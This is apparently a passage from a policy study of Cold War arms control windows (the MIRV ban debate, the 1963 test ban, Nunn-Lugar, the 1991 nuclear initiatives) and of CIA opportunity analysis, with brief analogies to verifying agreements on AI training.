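Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, decided against a ban. Both wanted to keep an American technological lead because the Soviet Union was catching up in number of missiles. Nixon also hoped to trade progress on arms for Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Kissinger advised him that a moratorium would limit his options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty.

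Others in the government shared Smith's view. His agency calculated that 400 large missiles with eight warheads each would let the Soviets aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the 1,054 American missile launchers, about three for each. Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, accepted in June that a ban was in the American interest, but reversed himself by September. Two members of Kissinger's own staff came to support Smith's proposal. When the CIA found early signs of a Soviet programme that summer, Kissinger saw them as a problem for his effort to prevent a ban.

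Nixon forbade Smith to offer the freeze, and the American delegation in Helsinki had no authority even to explore Soviet views on multiple warheads. The Soviet delegation did not mention multiple warheads either. Smith guessed that the Soviets were waiting for Congress to force the Americans to raise the subject.

Formal negotiations began in April 1970, and each side made an offer that the other was bound to refuse.

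| Term | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| Inspectors on site | required | none |

The Americans, who had nearly finished their tests, wanted to ban testing but not production. The Soviets, who had hardly begun theirs, wanted to ban production but not testing. Both were willing to ban deployment, but nobody could verify such a ban without inspectors, whom Moscow would not accept. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and still fail, and that they added the demand for inspectors for this purpose.

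The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited launchers but not multiple warheads. The Americans expected their 1,710 missiles to carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads in 1974 and added about 500 a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger and could carry more of them, so within a few years officials in Washington came to fear multiple warheads, where they had held the advantage.

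Kissinger later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the programme was the only funded offensive one available to answer the Soviet missile build-up, and that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. He added that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. He did not defend the outcome, and wrote that multiple warheads had doomed the approach taken in SALT.

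His account of Soviet silence is accurate for the Helsinki talks, but it proves little about what Moscow wanted. The American negotiators were under orders not to raise the matter, so any hints must have been faint or come from somebody else. The Soviets were also behind in the technology and may not have wanted to show how worried they were. The offer of April 1970 is better evidence for the sceptics, because the Soviets asked to keep the right to test, which suggests that they meant to catch up before they stopped. They had rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964 for a similar reason, since it would have kept them in second place.

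The Soviets had a stronger reason to accept a freeze in 1969. They were close to parity in launchers and wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defence, which Smith's proposal would have stopped. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of the two aides who had come to support the freeze, reported during the Helsinki talks that the Soviets seemed to be driving for a total ban on missile defences, which would logically lead to a ban on multiple warheads. So it is plausible that both sides would have preferred some deal to none, but Kieninger's sources are American, and he writes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted.

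A full treaty would probably have come too late. The SALT I agreements took two and a half years from the first exploratory meeting to the signing. At that pace, negotiators aiming for June 1970 would have had to start at the end of 1967, before the first American test. Brooke's moratorium was the only proposal quick enough, since Nixon could have announced it in a single speech and waited for an answer. If the Soviets had begun testing in the meantime, American radar would have detected it and the Americans could have resumed their own tests. The Joint Chiefs were right that a moratorium lacks a treaty's protections, but this one would have risked little beyond some delay.

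The window later partly reopened. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited multiple warheads by counting every missile of a type tested with them as carrying them. By the early 1990s Moscow had accepted inspectors, and the START II treaty, which never took effect, would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Negotiators could therefore pursue a ban again after about twenty years, but only with a different Soviet leadership and after both countries had built thousands of the warheads.

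### Which claim is strongest

The claim about multiple warheads is the most plausible of the three. The warning was based on a cause that engineers could confirm, and its date came from a test schedule circulated within the government. Nixon could decide for the United States and had a proposal before him. He would have had to announce a moratorium, Moscow would have had to join it, and both would have had to comply while monitoring each other by radar. Only Moscow's participation is seriously in doubt. The evidence does not show that a ban would have succeeded, but it supports a claim somewhere between George and Holl's weakest and middle senses of a missed opportunity.

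American support for a ban was broad, although the Pentagon wanted the weapon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute observes that neither side gave up a weapon it really wanted in the whole period. Still, Nixon's missile defence programme had survived in the Senate only by the vice president's casting vote. In the spring of 1970, senators voted 72 to 6 for Senator Brooke's resolution asking for an immediate suspension of new offensive and defensive deployments.

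The hydrogen bomb ranks second among the three cases. Verification was easier than in the other two because any test could be detected from outside the country, and postponing the Mike test would have set the Americans back only a few months. The weakness in the panel's case is that there is no sign Stalin would have agreed in the six months after it wrote. After that, the case depends on his death, which the panel could not have foreseen. A reasonable conclusion is that the delay was worth trying and that the ban had a small chance of success.

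International control of atomic energy ranks last of the three cases, although Stimson's warning is the most famous. Neither plan on offer met both conditions for a window, and the Soviet programme was under way before any American proposal reached Moscow. The claim that a window was missed could still pass Larson's test if Soviet archives showed that Stalin considered limiting his own programme in exchange for a limit on the American one. The evidence so far suggests that he did not.

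## Arms control windows that were used

In three cases, leaders took up an arms control proposal while they still could. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, the US Congress voted money to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the American and Soviet presidents gave up thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a signed agreement. By contrast, Senator Brooke's proposed moratorium on multiple warheads was ready in time in 1969, but Nixon did not want it.

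### The test ban, 1958–63

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from one of them, the American Bravo test of 1954, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world began to worry about radioactive material in their food. President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing but was reluctant to overrule the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs. Both wanted to preserve the American lead.

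The deadlock broke in late March 1958. A panel chaired by Hans Bethe told the White House that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban, although small underground explosions would be hard to detect. The panel also expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its lead. The Soviet Union then announced that it was halting its own tests. State Department officials, including the intelligence analyst Helmut Sonnenfeldt, judged that the Soviets probably saw a ban as a way to stop other countries from getting the bomb that required little sacrifice.

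Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then sent scientists to Geneva to work out what instruments could detect. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. On August 22, 1958, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on October 31.

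The technical agreement lasted about four months. In December, US Air Force analysts studying new underground tests concluded that earthquakes resembling small explosions were much more common than the Geneva scientists had thought. The White House's science advisers published the finding in January 1959, and Soviet negotiators dismissed it as a diversion. The Soviets were right to doubt it, because the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. But the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. In the meantime, American officials believed that a full ban was harder to check than it was.

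The negotiators still came close to a deal. Khrushchev had stopped insisting on a veto over inspections and suggested a fixed number of visits a year instead. By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed to ban all but small underground tests and to observe a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for their leaders to settle in Paris in May. On May 1, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement in Paris disappeared. Khrushchev resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and Kennedy followed two weeks later.

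Over the next two years the two sides moved closer on the number of inspections. The Americans had asked for 20 a year and came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviets had offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and by the end of 1962 were hinting at two or three again. The original 20 were meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors had picked among them at random, they would have had a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one of five secret tests with 20 visits, and a 14 per cent chance with three.

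Those odds would have been better with fewer earthquakes than the Air Force estimated, or if spies could tell inspectors where to look. Christian Herter, then acting Secretary of State, had said in 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad system. Khrushchev's reasons for resisting had little to do with statistics. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security, and allowing five visits instead of three would not have removed it. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gives the dispute over verifying underground tests as the reason a full ban was impossible in 1963.

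The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in a treaty, but Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial test ban until late the following spring. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that failure in Cuba had persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation no longer worked. The ban also made it harder for West Germany to build the bomb that Moscow feared, and came with an unwritten understanding that the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. Kennedy hoped the ban would put pressure on China. After secret letters between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963, negotiators met in Moscow on July 15. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on August 5, and the US Senate approved it 80 to 19.

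The negotiators could move so fast because the text had existed for years. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests but not underground ones. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called this politically impossible, but Eisenhower offered Moscow a version of it that April, and the Americans raised it again in 1961 and 1962. So for about four years before Moscow accepted a partial ban, compliance could have been verified and Washington would have accepted it. During that time, an analyst trying to anticipate the window needed only to watch for a change in Khrushchev's position.

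Nobody can say how long the window would have stayed open if the three governments hadn't used it. But it depended heavily on Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kennedy died in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964.

Because the treaty left out underground tests, both superpowers moved their testing underground, where it became routine. An agreement that capped AI training but ignored research on algorithms might have a similar result, since companies would put more effort into the work inspectors couldn't see. France and China refused to sign the test ban and tested in the atmosphere, France about 50 times. When a full ban was ready for signature in 1996, seismologists could detect much smaller explosions than the ones that had troubled the Geneva scientists. By 1999, when the US Senate rejected the full ban, politics was a bigger obstacle than verification.

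### The Nunn-Lugar programme, 1991

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Soon afterwards Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, traveled from a conference in Budapest to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), he came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviets keep control of their nuclear weapons. Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, was already proposing a billion dollars in humanitarian aid. They combined the two ideas in one amendment that would have paid for food deliveries, weapons dismantling, and housing and training for retired Soviet officers. Opponents attacked it as foreign aid during an economic slump, the White House gave little support, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it.

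Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, had led a six-month study of what would happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, which helped pay for the study, arranged for Carter to brief Nunn and Richard Lugar, a senator influential in the Republican Party. A few days later Carter briefed a larger group of senators. His team wrote that there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, the plan was to dismantle 15,000 weapons spread over Russia and three other republics. The Soviets could dismantle 2,000 a year without help, so the work would have taken them more than seven years.

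Carter warned that in those years weapons could go missing, inside the country or abroad, and that republics willing to give them up might change their minds once they were independent. Carter didn't say when the window would close, but senators could see what was closing it in the news every day.

Nunn and Lugar's new bill left out the deliveries of food and medicine. It offered up to $500 million from the defence budget, only for getting rid of weapons, and the sponsors called this a "national security issue, not a foreign aid issue". The White House was still lukewarm and said it needed no new authority or money that year. Congress passed the bill within days of the briefings, with $400 million, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12. The Soviet Union dissolved two weeks later.

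Congress turned down one bill and soon passed a similar one, which makes this the closest of the three cases to an experiment. Nunn later gave Carter's study much of the credit. In remarks published by the Clinton White House, he called its effect "astounding" and remembered a consensus forming in three to four weeks. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the first proposal had failed a week before the study came out, so the turnaround may have been even faster than he remembered.

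But other things had changed besides the study. The second bill had a prominent Republican sponsor and a narrower purpose, and analysts from Moscow had come to Washington to ask for exactly this kind of help. Soskis notes that Nunn was worried about Soviet weapons before he read the research, and thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without it, though almost certainly not as quickly.

Preparation had started well before the crisis. A six-month study published in November must have begun around May, three months before the coup. Carnegie had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation had also supported the field, so Carter's team didn't have to learn the subject from scratch.

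The window may have been longer than Carter's team said. Bush and Russian president Boris Yeltsin did not sign the first general agreement for the projects until June 17, 1992 (Budjeryn 2017, *Sen. Sam Nunn*), so the main work might not have started much later if the law had passed that spring. But Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus each inherited enough weapons to rank among the world's eight largest nuclear powers, and they might have bargained harder without an offer of American money. All three gave up their weapons in the following years. By 2009, the programme had helped dismantle or eliminate 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, however, criticises the programme as wasteful.

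### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991

On September 27, 1991, five weeks after the coup against Gorbachev failed, Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield. He invited Moscow to do the same but didn't make his own cuts depend on the answer. Gorbachev replied on October 5 with similar cuts. Yeltsin confirmed them early in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and added more. By one estimate, the two sides took about 17,000 weapons out of service.

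The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes a description of the initiatives as the "most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the arms race. The contents of the speech weren't new, even if the speech itself was spontaneous. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation that Nunn later co-founded, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already asked his staff whether tactical weapons were still useful. They recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive and unreliable, because more accurate conventional weapons could do the job. Paul Wolfowitz's policy staff at the Pentagon strongly opposed this. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s, and Gorbachev had proposed some of the same steps years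 earlier. The coup convinced Bush that instability in the Soviet Union was a serious threat, which settled a long-running argument among his officials.

A treaty on tactical weapons would have taken too long. START I, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate and another three to enter into force. Limits on tactical weapons are also harder to verify. Analysts can count missile silos and submarine tubes in satellite images, but inspectors would have to search storerooms for nuclear artillery shells. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the 2010 New START treaty for the United States, writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that neither country has been willing to let foreign inspectors into its warhead facilities.

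A window can be open even when the parties can't check each other, because a government needs checks only as far as cheating by the other side would hurt it. In the case of the initiatives, Powell's staff wanted to be rid of nuclear artillery for reasons unrelated to Moscow, so Bush would have lost little if Gorbachev had broken his word. The CIA doubted that Gorbachev could keep it. In a November 1991 report, excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, the agency calculated that carrying out his pledges would destroy almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads and predicted that Moscow would ask for American help to do it. A month later, the Nunn-Lugar law was in place to provide that help.

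Leaders can copy this method only for weapons they would be willing to give up unilaterally, and it leaves nothing to enforce. Gottemoeller reports that nearly thirty years later, the Trump administration was looking for a way to limit Russia's shorter-range warheads, and negotiators still had no agreed way to verify such a limit.

Bush may not have needed to act as quickly as it seemed in September 1991. Krepon (2021), a historian of arms control, dates its high point from 1986, when Moscow first accepted inspectors on its territory, to 1996. Yeltsin kept making agreements well after the Soviet Union collapsed. But Bush couldn't have known that he would, and a second coup could have brought in people who rejected all such agreements.

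### What the three cases have in common

| Case | Prepared beforehand | Left out | Time from crisis to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Partial ban, first offered in April 1959 | Underground tests | Nine months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| Nunn-Lugar | Harvard study, begun around May 1991 | Food and medicine | Under four months after the coup |
| Presidential initiatives | Military staff study; Scowcroft's and Gorbachev's earlier proposals | Treaty and inspections | Five weeks after the coup |

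In each case somebody had worked out the proposal before the crisis that made it acceptable, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. The sponsors gave up the part that caused the most trouble. Each proposal also had the backing of somebody who could carry it through, either a president or the chairman of the committee that wrote the defence budget.

These features do not guarantee an agreement. They come from three cases chosen because they succeeded, and the deal that negotiators nearly reached in 1960 had all of them too. Experts had spent two years on it, it exempted small underground tests, and the leaders were due to settle the last two points, but a spy plane incident stopped it. The proposals to postpone the hydrogen bomb test in 1952 and to suspend testing of multiple warheads in 1969 were also prepared and narrow, but the presidents at the time did not want them.

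Leaders' support therefore best separates these successes from the failures, but it is also the least informative feature, because governments rarely sign agreements their leaders oppose. An analyst would need to see beforehand that a leader was about to become willing. In 1963 the correspondence between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev contained signs of this, but hardly anybody could see the letters.

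The case for preparing options is stronger, because it is hard to see how Bush could have announced so much in five weeks without them. Still, governments and foundations pay for many studies that nobody uses, and historians seldom look for them. If nine studies in ten go unused, preparation may still be worth the money, since a study costs little compared with an arsenal. But in that case, the existence of a prepared option would be almost no evidence that a window is about to open. A fair test would start with a list of proposals drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

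### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt that using these windows did much good. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021), a former Pentagon official, argues that American governments regularly promised more from arms control than it delivered. He thinks Washington hoped to stabilise the balance of forces, while Moscow used the talks to pursue an advantage and sometimes violated the resulting agreements.

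His best example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide missile defences. Its supporters reasoned that if the Americans stopped building defences, the Soviets would need fewer missiles to get through. The Americans did stop, but the number of Soviet strategic weapons grew from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. The total Soviet stockpile, including shorter-range weapons, nearly tripled.

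The figures are strong evidence against the claim that the treaty ended the arms race. Krepon concedes that the agreements of 1963 and 1972 both led to countermoves that intensified the competition, and that the 1972 treaty removed only one of its causes. Much of the growth came from multiple warheads, which SALT I did not limit. The arsenals might have grown even larger if the two sides had also raced to build defences, but no one can measure that.

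Gottemoeller replies by citing the cuts that followed. By her figures, START I reduced each side's deployed long-range warheads from 12,000 to 6,000, and the treaties of 2002 and 2010 reduced them to about 2,200 and then 1,550, an overall cut of 87 per cent. Trachtenberg objects that START I merely returned the arsenals to their 1982 level, and that Russia kept modernising its weapons while the United States let its own age.

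Neither account shows how much of the fall was due to the treaties. The Cold War ended at the same time, and the presidential initiatives removed thousands of weapons without any treaty, which suggests that better relations caused much of the fall. The treaties did let each side confirm the cuts. New START inspections let American officials count Russia's deployed long-range warheads, but they never had inspections for the tactical weapons that Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to give up.

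The test ban looks more successful as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb than as a way to slow the superpowers down. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, even told the Senate that it might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes as saying that the ban did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. In March 1963, Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but by the end of that decade only six countries had openly tested a bomb.

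The ban was not the only reason for that, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American promises to defend allies also discouraged new nuclear powers. Nor does it fully answer Trachtenberg's complaint about what politicians promised. Kennedy's officials did present the ban as a way to limit the spread of the bomb, though some doubted it would work and thought it "worth a try". Nixon's administration told the Senate that the 1972 agreements would make the nuclear balance more stable, but that promise soon failed because of the race in multiple warheads.

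## Opportunity analysis in intelligence work

In the arms control cases, the people who noticed an opening were mostly scientists, senators and officials who already wanted an agreement. Intelligence agencies also employ analysts to look for openings, work that Americans call opportunity analysis. The analyst points out a chance to advance the government's aims and the means of using it, and officials decide whether to act. Much of what the public knows about the practice comes from Jack Davis, who held various CIA posts over some sixty years and taught the subject to other analysts.

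### Two kinds of warning and two tasks

Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning. In tactical warning, analysts try to find out who is about to attack, and when, where and how, so that the government can stop the attack or limit the damage. In strategic warning, they tell officials that a danger has grown or changed, well before there are signs of any particular attack. Analysts must therefore rely more on inference, and officials use the warning to decide how much to prepare. Davis points out that a householder can't know which night a burglar will come, but can still buy better locks when the neighbourhood becomes a more attractive target.

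Analysts could give a tactical warning about an agreement, for example that the other delegation has new instructions and will accept five inspections a year if somebody proposes them this week. They could also give a strategic warning, for example that inspectors will probably lose the ability to find hidden training runs within about five years. An agreement that takes years to prepare needs strategic warning, because by the time the signs are specific enough for a tactical one, it is too late to start building the verification equipment.

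Davis begins the paper by giving analysts two tasks, to warn officials of dangers and to alert them to "perceived openings to advance US policy objectives". But he defines both kinds of warning only in terms of threats, and he hardly mentions openings again until a passage on "action or opportunities analysis", where the opportunities are mostly ways to reduce the harm from a threat.

### Kent, Kendall and the right distance

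Americans have argued since the 1940s about how closely intelligence analysts should work with policymakers. Sherman Kent, a historian who later ran the CIA's work on national estimates, set out one view in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in 1949. Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, calls it probably the most influential book ever written on American intelligence analysis. An article in War on the Rocks describes Kent's model as a strict separation between analysts and policymakers, and names the political scientist Willmoore Kendall as the other main voice in the debate. Kendall criticized the book in a review the same year. He wanted analysts to help leaders reach their goals, above all by showing them which parts of a situation they could influence.

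During the test ban talks of 1962, an analyst who only made forecasts would have reported that Khrushchev would probably refuse more than three inspections a year. Kendall would have wanted to know why he refused and whether Washington could do anything about it. Since Khrushchev was afraid of exposing Soviet weakness, procedures that revealed less might have mattered more than the number of inspections.

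Kent was less strict about keeping analysts apart from officials than his reputation suggests. According to Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, he thought analysts would lose their independence and expertise if they got too close to officials, and the guidance they needed to be useful if they stayed too far away. He also said that intelligence officers, given three wishes, would ask to know everything, to be believed, and "to exercise an influence to the good in the matter of policy". Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a 2026 history of American analysis in the 1970s, uses the remark as an epigraph.

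Both men therefore wanted analysts to affect policy, but they disagreed about whether analysts would do so better by staying out of officials' business or by working on it. The CIA at first favored distance, and protecting analysts from officials' influence became a central professional value there. Davis writes that this distance often greatly reduced analysts' influence on policy, because officials gave little attention to papers that didn't help them do their jobs.

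### What officials asked for in the 1990s

Between 1991 and 1993, Davis interviewed Robert Blackwill, an ambassador and former senior director on the National Security Council staff, about what busy officials do and don't find helpful in intelligence. He published the interviews as *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis*. The CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), a guide to articles on the subject, reports that Blackwill and the other officials interviewed all wanted close contact, regular feedback, help that fitted their schedules, and information that filled particular gaps. They had less use for a report the more general and routine it was.

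Davis's *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* describes another official, who was spending more than sixty hours a week on important negotiations when the CIA sent him an article recounting the week's events. He was insulted. "I am the story", he said, and he asked the analysts to tell him something he didn't know. They might have told him which minister in the other capital was blocking a concession, or what the other delegation's instructions allowed, since he could learn neither at the negotiating table.

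Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1993 to 1995, wanted analysts to change how they reasoned as well as what they delivered. His main example was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, a companion paper on strategic warning, Davis (2002) writes that analysts had repeatedly judged in the year before the invasion that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and hardly anyone examined this assumption because nearly everyone shared it. MacEachin complained that analysts were competing in a "predictions sweepstake".

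His remedy became known as linchpin analysis. Suppose an analyst had used it in April 1960 to assess the chance of a test ban at the Paris summit. The analyst would start with the factors most likely to decide the outcome, such as Khrushchev's wish for a deal and the two points still in dispute, and write down what the forecast assumed about them, for instance that Khrushchev could safely be seen making concessions to Eisenhower. The analyst would then give the evidence for each assumption and end with signposts, which would show that an assumption was failing, and triggers, which could overturn the forecast at once. The shooting down of the American spy plane on May 1 was such a trigger, though only an analyst who knew about the secret flights could have listed it.

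MacEachin compared analysts to football scouts. A scout studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan, then watches the game and reports what the coach can exploit, rather than predicting the final score. The comparison fits treaties less well than contests, because both sides have to prefer a treaty to having none. A weakness that a scout would want to exploit may be the other side's reason to sign.

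The CIA taught a workshop on reaching officials through opportunity analysis about a dozen times in 1993 and 1994. It also wrote tradecraft notes for its analysts, including guidance on support for negotiations and on implementation analysis, which helps officials carry out a policy they have chosen. In 1996 a working group of the National Strategy Information Center, a think tank, concluded that analysts should help officials shape the future instead of trying to predict it. Kendall had held much the same view in 1949.

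### What an opportunity paper contains

An earlier publication by the same think tank lists four things an opportunity paper should identify: chances to advance American interests, weak points of foreign leaders and parties, factors the United States can influence, and the likely results of particular American actions. The chances could involve diplomacy, economic or military means, or covert action. The table applies the list to an invented case in which a government wants a rival to accept monitoring devices in its largest data centres.

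| Part of the paper | What the analyst might write | What the official decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to act | The rival's science ministry has asked privately how the devices work | Whether the government wants this agreement at all |
| Leaders' weak points | The rival's leader fears that an accident at home would be blamed on him | Whether to mention the subject or leave it alone |
| Factors open to influence | The rival's generals object to foreign staff on site more than to sealed devices | Whether to give up the demand for staff |
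| Likely results | A private offer would probably lead to talks, and a public demand would probably end them | Which approach to take, and when |

In Davis's division of labour, analysts identify and evaluate, while officials recommend and choose. Evaluating includes comparing costs and benefits, so an analyst may write that the rival would probably accept sealed devices and that inspectors would miss more violations with them than with staff on site. The analyst may not add that the government should make the offer.

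Analysts have to apply the rule even when they think a policy will fail. Davis says that if the president wants to try something unlikely to succeed, analysts should explain how unlikely it is and then help improve its chances. An analyst who believes a rival will never accept a cap on training should still tell the negotiators what would make acceptance most likely.

The list doesn't include how long the opportunity will last. Davis discusses timing mainly in terms of the official's schedule. He advises analysts to find out how far along officials are in their decisions, and he cites an analyst turned official who observed that officials delay decisions for many reasons, but never to wait for an intelligence report. A warning that a window is closing also needs an estimate of how long it will stay open.

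Linchpin analysis can help estimate when an opening will close, because the assumptions behind the opening also determine how long it lasts. In a hypothetical case, an analyst might write that the opening depends on the science minister keeping the leader's confidence. The minister's absence from an important meeting would be a signpost, and a spying scandal would be a trigger. This does not produce an exact date, but it shows officials what to watch and lets them check the reasoning.

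### How it has worked

Successes and failures are both hard to document because analysts do most of this work aloud, in telephone calls, briefings and meetings between agencies. Davis thinks they avoid putting it in writing partly because they are unsure about the ethics and partly because they don't understand how policy is made. Around 1980 a head of CIA analysis remarked that his analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own.

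In a July 1968 estimate, American analysts in effect described a closing window for a ban on multiple warheads. They explained that such a ban could be checked without inspectors only until flight testing ended.

An estimate of this kind covers only foreign forces, however, and the American tests were going to finish first. A White House memorandum written eleven months later contained the American schedule. Anyone who wanted to know when the window would close needed both documents. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Defense Department for thirty years, argues in *Warning Intelligence* that analysts need some knowledge of what their own leaders are doing, since otherwise they can misread the other side's response. She was concerned with military crises, but the argument is at least as strong for agreements, which one's own side can put out of reach without the other side doing anything.

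Putting the facts together would not have been enough, because Nixon and Kissinger did not want a ban. The episode is a success for the analysts, who were right about verification more than a year before the talks began.

According to the official review that Marchio quotes, US intelligence agencies did not warn that India was planning its first nuclear test, which took place on May 18, 1974. The review found that this had "denied the US Government the option of considering diplomatic or other initiatives" to prevent the test. Nobody can say whether diplomacy would have worked, and India's government may have been determined to test whatever Washington offered. The review supports only the weakest of George and Holl's claims, that officials lost the chance to try.

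Kissinger complained that August about not getting adequate warning of crises. William Colby, who headed the American intelligence agencies, responded with the alert memorandum, a short paper giving senior officials an explicit warning. One, in February 1975, concerned southern Lebanon. Colby wrote to Kissinger that a return to serious fighting there between Israel and Palestinian guerrillas could upset diplomatic progress over the Golan Heights and the Palestinians. Kissinger's adviser on the region, Robert Oakley, agreed and called it "a very real threat". The analysts were using a threat warning to protect an opening that Kissinger was already pursuing, so they didn't have to persuade him that the diplomacy was worthwhile.

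The agencies sent fifteen alert memoranda in the first year. A study in August 1975 found that senior officials saw the memoranda and noted their message, which does not show that they acted on them. Colby later admitted to a number of false alarms but believed that some warnings had led officials to stop the event the analysts had predicted. If he was right, the evidence for his best cases is that the predicted events did not happen. The same is true of the success Davis mentions from the early 1990s, when American officials helped defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan.

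In November 1991 the CIA predicted that Moscow would ask for American help in destroying tactical warheads, a forecast that a president could act on. But Senator Nunn gave a Harvard study much of the credit for the law that paid for such help. Although the CIA saw the opportunity, outsiders who were free to recommend a programme seem to have had more influence on Congress.

### Why warning is mostly about threats

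American warning intelligence grew out of surprise attacks and crises. Grabo traces the specialty to the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin led analysts to draw up indicator lists, which set out the steps an enemy would probably take before starting a war. After North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, the agencies set up a Watch Committee, which met every week for most of the next 25 years. Grabo defines warning as forecasting events "which could adversely affect our national interests or security".

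Grabo discusses arms control only as a problem of catching the other side cheating. She also lists an offer to negotiate on the eve of an attack among the simple tricks that have lulled victims. Japanese diplomats were still talking in Washington when their navy attacked Pearl Harbor, so suspicion of such offers is reasonable. But an analyst looking for openings would treat a sudden offer of talks as possible evidence that the other side had changed its mind. In 1963, American officials had to decide whether Khrushchev's new interest in a partial test ban was sincere. An agency that trains its analysts mainly to spot attacks will be better at finding reasons to doubt an offer than to explore it.

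Official definitions have slowly broadened. Marchio describes a 1975 directive that limited strategic warning to possible military action by the Soviet Union and its allies, China or North Korea. In 1979 the agencies extended warning to any event of major importance to American security and appointed a senior officer to lead the work. The Director of National Intelligence abolished that post and its staff in 2011. The goals of the 2019 National Intelligence Strategy include "anticipatory intelligence", which covers identifying new opportunities as well as warning of threats.

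Some recent writers want warning to cover opportunities as well as threats. Gentry and Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, describe it as long-range analysis that alerts leaders to threats and opportunities that require action. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the National Intelligence University, agrees that leaders need to know about opportunities but admits that nobody has properly defined opportunity warning. Proctor asks whether the term should cover only actions that make a threat less likely or less harmful, or also chances to gain a benefit. An agreement to prevent dangerous AI would count even under the narrow definition.

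Proctor also asks whether methods designed for threats would work for opportunities, and some should. To track a threat, Proctor suggests asking which steps have to happen before it arrives and how long they take. An analyst could ask the same about a developer learning to hide a training run. Indicator lists are harder to adapt, because they are meant to reveal one adversary's preparations, and a window can close without anyone intending it, through an election at home, a discovery in a university or a fall in the price of chips.

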